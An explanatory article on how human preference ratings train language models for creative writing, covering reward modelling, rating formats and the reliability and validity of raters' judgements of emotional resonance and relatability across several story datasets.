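# How reliable are human ratings of writing as a training signal for language models?

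## How do people's ratings of writing become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot write down as a rule for a program to check, such as whether the first paragraph of a story is any good. People read paragraphs and say which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to write paragraphs like the ones they chose. These people are called raters, and each score, vote or choice between two texts that they give is called a preference rating.

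The method was used on prose before ChatGPT made it widely known. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had a language model continue short excerpts from books and trained it on raters' choices among the continuations. Developers have since changed many details but still follow the same basic procedure.

### From a choice to a trained model

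The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, the developer takes a model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text and trains it to follow instructions. Raters then compare samples of its output, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, the developer trains the first model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

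Suppose the developer asks the model for the opening of a story about a woman clearing out her late father's house, and the model writes two versions.

*Opening A:* My father labelled everything: the fuse box, the good scissors, the jar of smaller jars. In the freezer I found a lasagne marked "Ruth, Tuesday", and I stood there working out which Tuesday.

*Opening B:* The house was full of memories. As Ruth walked through the silent rooms, tears filled her eyes, and she understood that grief is only love with nowhere to go.

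A rater reads two openings written for the same prompt and picks one. The dataset records the prompt, the opening she chose and the one she rejected, but not her reasons. In the simplest version, it doesn't record whether she was asked "Which is better written?", "Which moved you more?" or "Which is closer to your own life?", although one reader might pick different openings for the first two questions. A dataset about overall quality is therefore weak evidence about emotional resonance (how strongly a text moves its reader) or relatability (how far a reader recognises their own life or feelings in it).

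The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number, the reward. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is much older than language models. It gives each text a hidden strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, the formula becomes

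P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that A wins is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 88% if it is higher by 2. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap between rewards. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another text's reward.

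Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices in the dataset. The loss for each row is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). For our rater's row, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model currently scores A above B by 1, and 1.31 if it scores B above A by 1, which leads to a larger adjustment. Once the average loss over all rows is low, the reward model can score openings that no rater has seen.

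The formula gives each text a single strength, so a reward can't distinguish readers who are unsure from readers who disagree with each other. A predicted 73% preference for A could mean that each reader picks A about three times in four, or that 73% of readers always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the second case, the gap between the two texts' strengths reflects the size of the majority rather than each reader's uncertainty, and training towards A disappoints the same 27% of readers every time.

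In the reinforcement learning step, the writing model produces new openings, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the writing model so that high-scoring openings become more likely. Raters may take no part in this step. Ziegler and colleagues trained versions of their model for style on as few as 5,000 human choices, but the reinforcement learning used two million generated continuations. A reward model therefore has to generalise from relatively few judgements to many more texts, which may not resemble the ones raters read.

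This is one reason for adding a penalty that keeps the writing model near its starting point. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

R = r − β × log(π / ρ),

where r is the reward, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much drift costs. If the trained model has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a given opening, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the opening loses 0.3 of its reward. Averaged over everything the model writes, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and most descriptions of RLHF speak of a "KL penalty".

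The penalty encourages the model to keep some variety in its output and holds it within the range of texts where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. In the book-excerpt task, the raters judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. When the penalty is too weak, the result can be over-optimisation, which is training past the point where the quality the reward is meant to measure stops improving.

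Developers vary this method in several ways. Some collect new ratings during training, on text from the current version of the model, and use them to refit the reward model. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the writing model directly on the chosen and rejected texts. In best-of-n sampling, the writing model stays unchanged but produces several drafts, and the reward model picks one. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts, can also replace the raters. This saves money, but the judge's ratings may not match readers' preferences.

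### The forms a rating can take

The oldest and most familiar way to rate writing is on a scale. A rater reads one text and gives it a number, perhaps from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent. These scores are easy to average, and they let a rater say that two texts are both bad. But there is no fixed standard for what a 4 means. *UniCreative* (2026), which describes a reward model for creative writing, argues for comparisons because a score of 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, while in a choice between two texts each is judged against the other.

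In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two texts and picks one, as with the openings above. Some interfaces allow a tie, and others ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so no tie. Developers commonly keep only the winner, even when raters have recorded how strong their preference was. Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, was an exception. Its reward model was trained using a loss with a margin, which required a larger gap between the two texts' scores when the preference was stronger.

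A rater who sees more than two texts can pick the best one, as Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to do with sets of four. In a best-worst choice, the rater also picks the worst. With four texts, these two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, because the best text beats the other three and the middle two both beat the worst. The order of the middle two remains unknown.

Readers also rate writing without being hired to. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is a binary rating of one text, and an upvote on a forum is a public vote that any reader can choose to cast. Stories tend to collect more votes the more they are seen, so the votes need some cleaning before they can be used to compare stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built 43,827 training pairs from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, where users post stories in answer to a prompt. They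 discarded stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose counts were within 25% of each other. They kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later, so that a longer time online could not explain its lead, and they balanced the pairs so that the longer story did not usually win.

Some data is based even less directly on readers' judgements. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, paired stories of a similar kind from the Chinese site Douban and treated the one with more readers as preferred. Readership partly reflects decisions people made before reading the story, based on a title or an author's name. For roughly 30,000 other pairs, the researchers had a language model rewrite a human author's story, for example with a different ending, and labelled the original as preferred. They checked 20 samples to test the assumption that the original was better. In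 the dataset, these pairs look the same as pairs that a rater compared.

Almost any of these forms of rating can be turned into pairs. A developer with scores from 1 to 5 can pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with one that scored lower, then train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs. This conversion hides the fact that some formats yield more reliable ratings than others.

### Reliability and validity

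The whole pipeline serves as a measuring instrument. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe its assumptions: that each rater has a preference about the text, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. Psychologists who design tests have long asked two separate questions to determine whether such an instrument works.

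Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts rather than from the raters or chance. It is high if a second group of similar raters would put the same texts in nearly the same order. Evidence about reliability comes from agreement, which is how much more often than chance different raters give a text the same judgement, and from test-retest consistency, which is how often one rater gives a text the same judgement when asked again later.

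Validity is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a rater asked to score how moving stories are gives high marks to any story in which somebody dies. He gives the same stories the same marks a month later, and a colleague with the same habit always agrees with him. Their scores are highly reliable, but they measure whether somebody dies in the story. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person rating a chatbot may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may be perfectly consistent. Repeating the question will not expose the difference, so someone has to find out how the raters understood the word.

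The opposite case is a reader who reports honestly how much each story moved her, but whose answers depend heavily on how tired she is and what she read just before. Her scores measure the right thing, but any single score is weak evidence about the story. Collecting more scores would help, because the effects of tiredness and mood tend to cancel out, but it would not correct for a rater who counts deaths. Still, scores that are mostly noise cannot closely track any quality of the text, however well the rater understood the question.

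### How researchers put a number on agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of texts or pairs on which two raters gave the same answer. It is easy to misread because two people choosing between A and B by coin toss would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters reached, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

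kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two raters each answer yes or no to "Did this story move you?" for 100 stories and agree on 70. If each said yes to half the stories, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for yes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for no, or 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each instead said yes to 80 stories, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 70 matching answers give a kappa of only 0.06. For pairwise choices where each side wins about half the time, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50.

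Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each rater has read only some of the stories. Researchers can also choose how much small disagreements count relative to large ones. On a five-point scale, plain kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Alpha can weight disagreements by the square of the distance, so that the second pair counts sixteen times as much as the first.

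For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. If those differences account for 30% of the variation in single scores, the ICC for one rater is 0.30. Researchers also have to decide whether to count differences in raters' strictness as error. An "absolute agreement" ICC includes them, while a "consistency" ICC leaves them out because strictness alone doesn't change the order of the texts.

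An ICC can describe one rater or the average of several, and the second figure is higher whenever reliability is positive but imperfect. When several people score a story independently, their private moods and slips partly cancel in the average, while whatever they all respond to in the story remains. The Spearman-Brown formula links the two figures:

ICC of the average of k raters = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁),

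where ICC₁ is the figure for one rater. With ICC₁ at 0.30, the average of five raters reaches 0.68 and the average of ten reaches 0.81. Nobody has become a better judge along the way. Read in the other direction, an ICC of 0.80 for an average of ten raters means about 0.29 for each of them alone.

The lower figure is often the relevant one for training, because many datasets hold a single judgement per comparison. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, sent 5% of their comparisons to five raters each to estimate agreement. The formula also shows only that the average is more reliable. If all ten raters are biased toward long stories, the average will reflect that bias more exactly than any single rating.

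### Writing has no answer key

Much of this machinery is unnecessary in mathematics and programming, where a program can compute the reward directly by comparing an answer with the correct one or by running code against its tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) contrasts such checkable tasks with writing, where the reward has to be learned.

Lambert illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he got by giving two chatbots the same request. A reader asked which poem is better can only give a preference, whereas a question such as who is president of the United States has a right answer. If the request says that every sentence must begin with the letter g, a program can check that, but not whether the poem is worth reading. A rater's choice shows only which of the two poems the rater preferred, and both may be poor.

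Researchers in translation and summarisation have long used measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a model's text by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference. This comparison makes little sense for stories because, as Fein and colleagues point out, two authors can answer one prompt with different and equally valid stories. In *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, a survey of story evaluation, Yang and Jin (2024) therefore favour measures built on human standards. They note that some of these standards are more subjective than others, and list character development, interestingness, empathy and surprise among those that personal preference may sway. Grammar is less subjective, but it is rarely why people read stories.

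*Aligning Autoresearch* proposes training a reward model to score prize-winning fiction and other published work above the output of current models, without collecting new ratings. This method still relies on human judgement, because juries and editors selected the work.

Models are trained to earn high ratings, and researchers then usually collect a fresh set of ratings to test whether the training worked. Problems with known answers would expose a mathematics model that had only learned to please its graders, but there is no equivalent test for writing. Ziegler and colleagues used raters from the same company for both training and testing, an arrangement they called "perilous". A good result in such a test shows that the model has learned to match these raters' judgements, including their quirks, but not whether those judgements capture what people wanted from the writing. They therefore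 published samples of the models' writing so that readers could judge for themselves.

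## What are raters asked when they judge emotional resonance or relatability?

Raters who judge how moving a story is could be answering any of several questions. If a story opens with Ruth finding a lasagne that her late father had labelled for her, raters may consider whether they understand what Ruth feels, whether they felt anything themselves, or whether the scene resembles something in their own lives. They may also set their own reactions aside and guess whether the scene would move most readers.

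One person's answers to these questions can differ. A reader who has never lost anyone may understand Ruth perfectly but feel very little. Someone who cleared out a parent's house last year may recognise every detail but find the passage too neat to be moving. An editor who has read hundreds of stories about grief may be unmoved but quite sure that other people will cry. Researchers use words such as "empathy", "engagement" and "emotional resonance" for all of these reactions, and the same word can mean different things in different datasets or in different parts of one form.

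### The wording in story datasets

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 short stories by people and by ten story-generation systems. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria, two of which concern the reader's response.

The form defines empathy as "how well you understood the characters' emotions", whether or not the rater agreed with them. But its descriptions of the scores don't consistently follow that definition. A 1 means that the characters seemed apathetic, and a 3 means that the rater recognised specific emotions, such as sadness or fear, in at least one of them. For a 5, at least one character must have "completely involved you on an emotional level". A rater who understood every emotion in a story but shared none of them could therefore justify a 5 by the definition and a 3 by the descriptions.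 The description of a 4 also includes relatability, since it mentions minor details that kept the rater from completely relating to a character. The researchers expected the whole task to take 90 to 120 seconds, so raters had little time to notice these inconsistencies.

HANNA's other reader-centred criterion, engagement, mostly measures interest. A 1 means the rater was bored and glad the story was over, and a 5 means she wished there was a sequel. A good thriller could earn a 5 without moving anybody. In one example from Chhun and colleagues, an exterminator must fight every animal he ever killed before he can enter heaven. One rater gave the human-written version 1 for empathy and 4 for engagement.

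Among the machine-written stories, scores for engagement and coherence (whether the story makes sense) had a rank correlation of 0.62, the highest for any pair of criteria. This may partly reflect the age of the systems. It is hard to be engaged by a story one cannot follow, and even GPT-2, one of the best of these systems, averaged 3.3 for coherence, compared with 4.4 for human authors.

Other researchers use the same labels for different things. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), the "empathy" questions cover whether readers could empathise with the characters and situations, and whether the text led to introspection or new insights. The "engagement" questions cover whether the text engaged readers emotionally and whether they felt a need to keep reading. Upsetting the reader might therefore raise a story's empathy score on HANNA's form but its engagement score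 on this one. Pooling the two datasets by matching column names would mix different measurements.

*NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses all six of HANNA's labels to rate interactive stories, which a model builds around a user's account of their own situation. Its form for human raters defines empathy as how fully the story "understands and conveys the emotional reality of the situation". A rater could give a high score for this without feeling anything. The researchers also had LLM judges score stories for empathy, but gave them a different definition, which concerns whether the model responds to the user's emotional needs with appropriate warmth and restraint. The different wording may partly explain any difference between human and LLM empathy scores.

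Some datasets mention emotional resonance in their description but have no separate score for it. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts in English and Chinese. The paper names emotional resonance as one of three dimensions of creative quality, alongside creativity and stylistic sophistication, and defines it as the "capacity to evoke authentic responses". This definition makes resonance a property of the text, which a rater would have to judge on behalf of readers in general.

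However, the raters didn't score resonance separately. They gave each text a single overall score from 0 to 3, with 3 for creative work of publishable quality and 2 for competent but predictable writing. The printed guidelines cover following the prompt, structure, content, language and the conventions of each genre. The closest they come to resonance is an item for non-fiction about whether the author's emotion comes across as genuine. The raters' eight hours of training did cover "subjective quality dimensions", so they may well have considered resonance, but an overall score doesn't show how much it counted. A moving but predictable story would fit the description of a 2. WritingPreferenceBench therefore tests reward models on overall quality.

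### Questionnaires from the psychology of reading

Psychologists have studied readers' responses to stories for longer, and they usually ask several questions about each response. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) measures how absorbed a reader becomes in a story, which it calls transportation, using 15 items scored from 1 to 7. Eleven items suit any story, including whether the reader could picture the events, whether her mind wandered, whether she wanted to know the ending and whether the story affected her emotionally. One of the eleven is about whether the events are relevant to her everyday life. The other four items are about how vividly she imagined particular things in the story.

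To validate the scale, Green and Brock checked that its scores were related to readers' general tendency to become absorbed in experiences and were largely separate from how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. As their theory predicted, readers with higher transportation scores also held beliefs closer to those the story implied and marked fewer passages as ringing false. This is good evidence that the scale measures absorption. But the total combines attention, imagery, feeling and personal relevance, so two readers can get the same total with very different answers, and it can't be used as a score for emotional resonance alone.

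*Measuring Narrative Engagement* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2009) separates these things. Its 12-item scale has three items each for understanding the story, paying attention to it, responding emotionally and feeling present in its world. The understanding items are about difficulty making sense of the plot or the characters. The emotional items cover whether the story affected the viewer, whether she felt happy or sad along with the main characters and whether she felt sorry for any of them. A viewer who understood everything and felt nothing would score high on understanding and low on emotion. On HANNA's form, a reader with the same response would have to choose one number.

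The researchers developed the scale with film and television viewers in two countries. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items people tend to answer alike, and then checked whether the same groups appeared in new data. They also showed that the scores predicted enjoyment and attitudes in line with the story.

*Exploring Absorbing Reading Experiences* (Kuijpers, Hakemulder and colleagues, 2014) describes the Story World Absorption Scale, which applies a similar approach to written fiction. Its 18 items cover attention, transportation, emotional engagement and mental imagery, and the researchers also used factor analysis to check that the items fell into these groups. The emotional engagement items focus on the main character, including whether the reader felt sympathy for her, felt connected to her and could imagine being in her place. A reader who was moved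 by the story's language or ending but did not much care for its heroine would have little chance to report being moved.

These scales are self-reports, and a factor analysis can show that the items belong together but not that people report their feelings accurately. Collecting enough responses for training would also take raters a lot of work. HANNA's raters gave 19,008 scores. If they had instead filled in the 18-item absorption scale for every story, they would have given 57,024.

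### Relatability

Few studies ask raters about relatability by name, but *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) does. In the study, 31 people aged 61 to 82 read four short stories, each told by a fictional older person trying to change a health habit. A language model had written two of the stories around the reader's own habits and obstacles, while the other two were the same for everyone. After each story, the readers gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for empathy, understanding, relatability, relevance and authenticity.

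Personalised stories scored 0.40 points higher for relatability and 0.58 points higher for relevance. Empathy did not differ reliably after the researchers corrected for testing five outcomes. They point out that readers can recognise their own situation in a story without identifying with the narrator. One reader enjoyed a humorous story but empathised most with a plainer one, because its situation was familiar.

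The study is weak evidence that empathy and relatability are separate responses, though. More than half of all the scores for each were at the maximum of 7, which left little room for personalisation to raise either. When the readers had to pick one of the four stories, 24 of the 31 chose a personalised one as the most relatable, and 22 chose a personalised one when asked which they empathised with most. The effect on relatability was also less robust than the effect on relevance, and the findings may not generalise much to fiction because the texts were health stories of about 350 words.

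Of the 29 readers who gave explanations, 20 recognised their own patterns of behaviour in the stories, 12 mentioned demographic similarities, and 18 discussed whether the narrator's strategy would be useful to them. So even when readers are asked explicitly about relatability, they must decide for themselves what kind of similarity counts.

Most researchers interested in relatability measure something close to it instead. *MirrorStories* (2024), which also concerns personalised stories, asked raters "To what extent do you relate to the main character of the story?" on a five-point scale. This is a reasonable substitute, but people also say they relate to characters they merely like, and a reader might see her own life in the plot or a minor character instead.

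Relevance is another substitute. In HANNA, it means how well a story matches its prompt. Huang and colleagues use the user's own situation as the prompt, so their relevance score reflects how closely the story fits the user's "emotional situation and central dilemma". This is closer to relatability than any item on their form that mentions emotion or empathy.

Shen and colleagues (2023) had raters compare two people's true stories in *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives*. According to *Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (Manzoor, Wang and colleagues, 2024), raters read summaries of both stories and score from 1 to 4 how much the two narrators would empathise with each other. They also score how similar the stories are in their events, emotions and morals, meaning what a reader takes away from them. Stories can be similar in one of these ways but not another. For example,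 two people may both spend a weekend at home, but only one may be lonely. Across the dataset's 2,000 pairs, similarity of moral was the best predictor of the empathy score, followed by events and then emotions. If the same is true when people read about others, someone could relate to a story without having been through anything like it. But the raters were predicting how two strangers would respond to each other, not reporting whether a story resembled their own lives.

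### When two readers answer different questions

Suppose Ruth's story continues:

*I ate the lasagne on a Thursday, standing at his sink. Then I washed the dish, dried it, and put it back in the cupboard marked DISHES.*

Anna and Tom both read this carefully. They see that Ruth is grieving and trying to keep her father's order in place, but neither is moved. They score it for empathy on HANNA's form. Anna goes by the definition and gives it a 5 because she understood Ruth completely. Tom goes by the descriptions and gives it a 3 because he recognised an emotion but did not share it.

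A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that Anna and Tom have different tastes. Their average is a 4, which on this form means the reader was emotionally involved except for some minor details, and that describes neither of them. Matching scores can also mislead. Maria, whose own father labelled his cupboards, is in tears and gives a 5, the same score as Anna, so a reward model would learn the same thing from both.

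Psychologists call a question measurement-invariant if it works the same way for everyone who answers it. The empathy question doesn't, a problem known as measurement non-invariance. As with the two readings of "helpful", checking each reader's consistency over time won't reveal the problem, because next month Anna would give another 5 and Tom another 3. This problem may partly explain why agreement on empathy in HANNA is only modest, but HANNA uses a single item for each criterion, so it is hard to tell how much it contributes.

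Ghafouri and colleagues stress that the two explanations for such a disagreement call for different remedies. If readers differ in what moves them, a developer might train models for different tastes. If they understood the question differently, the developer should fix the rating form first, because a model personalised for Anna and Tom would only learn how each of them reads instructions.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need several items on the same concept and a record of who gave each answer. They can look for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups that match on the underlying quality still answer one item differently. If one group of raters gives much higher empathy scores than another, but both give the same answers about whether the stories affected them emotionally, the empathy item probably means something different to each group. This method requires many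 raters, and it works only if the items used for matching mean the same thing to everyone.

A simpler approach is to ask raters for their reasons. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) asked some of the three people who had rated stories on narrative structure for the study, and found that they had often formed different but valid interpretations of the same text. Such differences can cause disagreement however the form is worded. Another reader might think that Ruth puts the dish away out of old resentment at her father's rules, and he and Anna would then disagree about Ruth's feelings even if they understood the question in the same way.

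## Do different raters agree?

Two people who score the same story for emotion tend to agree only slightly, and raters disagree roughly as much about originality and surprise. It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from taste. Averages over several raters are more reliable, and most published figures describe these averages.

### Three raters for each story

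Chhun and colleagues hired the raters for HANNA's 1,056 stories through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. To guard against careless work, they admitted only workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, rejected scores that took less than 30 seconds, and had each worker type the name of the first character in the story. Raters also saw a human-written story for the same prompt, to give them a common standard.

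Even so, the ICC for the average of three raters was only 0.34 for empathy, so about a third of the variation in the averaged scores came from the stories. The other criteria ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. Raters could differ widely even on complexity, where agreement was highest. For the human-written story about the exterminator who must fight every animal he killed, the three complexity scores were 1, 3 and 4.

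To get the figure for a single rater, which matters more for training, we can solve the Spearman-Brown formula for ICC₁:

ICC₁ = ICC_k / (k − (k − 1) × ICC_k),

where ICC_k is the figure for the average of k raters. For empathy this is 0.34 / (3 − 2 × 0.34), or about 0.15. The same formula shows how many raters would bring the average to 0.80, a common target for a psychological test:

k = 0.80 × (1 − ICC₁) / (ICC₁ × (1 − 0.80)).

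For empathy, a researcher would need 23.3 raters per story, rounded up to 24, instead of three. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the original ICC runs from 0.25 to 0.41. The researcher would need 36 raters if the ICC were 0.25 and 18 if it were 0.41. At HANNA's pay rate of $0.28 per rater for each story, rating the whole dataset would cost about $7,100 with 24 raters per story, compared with about $890 with three.

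These calculations assume that the extra raters would be as reliable as the original ones, that all the raters would make their mistakes independently, and that the stories and the form would stay the same. The first assumption is doubtful because three workers supplied more than 78% of HANNA's ratings. Its ICCs therefore largely describe how well those three people agreed with each other, and another 21 people might agree with them more or less closely.

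### Five raters for each text

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, collected ratings of 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half, all about love, longing, friendship, hope or despair. One reads, in translation, "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Five graduate students, all native Persian speakers, attended a calibration session and then scored every text from 1 to 3 on six criteria.

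Their form defines emotion as the sentence's ability to evoke a specific emotion in "the reader", so raters had to judge a text's likely effect on readers in general. A 2 means the emotion is recognisable but muted or generic, and a 3 means it is strong and unmistakable. Each rater spent only about two hours on the whole task, or 36 seconds per text for all six scores.

The ICC for the average of the five raters was 0.415 for emotion. This is higher than HANNA's 0.34 for empathy only because it averages five raters instead of three. For one rater, the ICC is 0.415 / (5 − 4 × 0.415), or about 0.12, which is slightly lower than HANNA's 0.15. The table gives the published figures for both datasets and the same two calculations for every criterion.

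| Texts | Criterion | ICC of the average | 95% interval | ICC of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (three raters) | Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.30 | 10 |
| | Relevance | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 | 0.24 | 13 |
| | Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.22 | 15 |
| | Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 | 0.15 | 24 |
| | Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 | 0.12 | 30 |
| | Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 | 0.11 | 31 |
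| Persian texts (five raters) | Elaboration | 0.557 | none given | 0.20 | 16 |
| | Fluency | 0.491 | none given | 0.16 | 21 |
| | Creativity | 0.489 | none given | 0.16 | 21 |
| | Emotion | 0.415 | none given | 0.12 | 29 |
| | Attractiveness | 0.399 | none given | 0.12 | 31 |
| | Originality | 0.395 | none given | 0.12 | 31 |

The results for the Persian texts are approximate because each published ICC is an average of two figures, one for the human texts and one for the machine texts.

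An earlier study found much higher agreement on what appear to be the same 200 texts. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) had two raters answer twelve questions about each text on a five-point scale, three for each of four criteria. One of the elaboration questions was whether the sentence conveyed a specific feeling well. The ICC for elaboration was 0.69 for both human and machine texts. Even if that figure describes the average of the two raters, the ICC for a single rater would be about 0.53, compared with 0.20 in the later study.

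The texts can't explain such a large gap. An average of three answers is steadier than a single answer, and a five-point scale lets raters record smaller differences than a three-point scale. The criteria also changed between the studies, with elaboration covering only concrete and sensory detail in the later one. Two raters are also more likely than five to happen to think alike. So an ICC for "emotion" or "elaboration" depends as much on the rating form and the group of raters as on the writing.

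### Are emotional criteria the least reliable?

In HANNA, raters agreed slightly less about coherence and surprise than about empathy, even though whether a story makes sense seems a more objective question than whether its characters' emotions come across. These intervals overlap, and the one for coherence contains the whole interval for empathy, so the true order could be different. The clearest difference is that raters agreed less about empathy than about complexity, where the intervals don't overlap, but the data don't show that empathy was the least reliable criterion.

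The Persian ratings show a similar pattern. Emotion ranked fourth of six, just above attractiveness and originality, and without intervals there is no good reason to think these three differ.

Raters agreed most about complexity in HANNA and about elaboration in the Persian texts. Both concern how much there is in a text, which is partly visible on the page, so raters may find it easier to agree about them. Modarres and colleagues counted the distinct words in each text, leaving out common ones such as "the", and found a rank correlation of 0.67 between the counts and the raters' scores for elaboration. Closer agreement makes the scores more reliable, but it doesn't make them a better guide to whether the text is good.

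Raters in *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) agreed slightly more about how enjoyable a story was than about its grammar, even though enjoyment is closer to a reader's own response. Three crowd workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the title, common sense and the question "How enjoyable do you find the story?" The researchers measured agreement by correlating each rater's score with the mean of the other two. For enjoyment, the correlations were 0.68 for five-sentence stories, 0.54 for longer fiction and 0.50 for news stories. The grammar correlations were lower, at 0.64, 0.51 and 0.46, because some raters were much stricter about mistakes than others.

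If the raters are interchangeable, a correlation of 0.54 with the mean of two others corresponds to about 0.46 between individuals. That is well above HANNA's 0.22 for engagement, but differences in the stories may account for much of the gap. For longer fiction, average enjoyment scores ranged from 1.8 for the weakest system to 3.5 for GPT-3, so raters often only had to notice that one story was nearly unreadable.

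People can also agree about a quality that is hard to define. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,200 concepts that people use to judge texts, from whether a joke ends with a surprise to its "comic voice". People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that one language model could not convey to another in words, however well it phrased the instructions. The concepts don't represent emotional resonance in particular, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will disagree about a quality just because it is hard to define.

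The best evidence for the usual view comes from the pairs of true stories that raters scored for how much the two narrators would empathise with each other. Manzoor and colleagues suspected that poor agreement was limiting the models they trained on these scores, so they had eight people score ten of the pairs again. When the raters read the full stories, they agreed fairly well on how similar the events were (Krippendorff's alpha 0.40), but hardly at all on how similar the emotions were (0.09) or how much the narrators would empathise with each other (0.03).

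The same eight people also scored summaries of the stories. For the summaries, alpha was 0.06 for emotion and 0.11 for empathy, the reverse of their order for the full stories. Ten pairs are too few to rank criteria with alphas this close. The gap between events and the other two criteria is more convincing because it was large for both summaries and full stories.

But even this gap disappeared in a second set of stories, which GPT-4o wrote in Urdu. Four native speakers scored pairs of these stories, and agreement was highest for empathy (0.39), followed by emotion (0.32) and events (0.21). The researchers had told GPT-4o to vary how similar the pairs were, which may have made differences in empathy unusually easy to see. Still, anyone who claims that emotional judgements are always the least reliable would have to explain both this result and the scores in HANNA.

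### Do experienced raters agree more?

The highest agreement on whole stories between individual raters with relevant training comes from *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023). Twelve language models and five people wrote about single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. The raters were ten creative-writing students, all with experience of marking such work. Two of them scored each of the 65 stories, giving up to ten points on each of ten criteria.

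The creative-writing students' ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.54), weighted so that a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The correlation between the two raters' total scores was 0.58. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams call their kappa "moderate" agreement, and Chhun and colleagues use the same word for the upper part of HANNA's range. But HANNA's figures are for averages of three raters, and none of its criteria exceeds 0.30 for one rater, so the students agreed considerably more than "moderate" suggests.

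Experience may be only part of the reason. The students received all their stories at once and could change earlier scores, so they could compare thirteen answers to the same prompt. The marking scheme was also quite specific, with criteria for spelling and grammar, plot, Toole's style and whether both characters appeared. None of the criteria covered emotional impact, so the study can't show whether experienced raters would agree about that.

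The single kappa for all ten criteria may also overstate how much the raters agreed. Stories averaged 7.3 for structure, which includes spelling and grammar, but only 3.4 for dark humour. Two raters who agreed only that the stories deserved higher scores for structure than for dark humour would still have a positive kappa.

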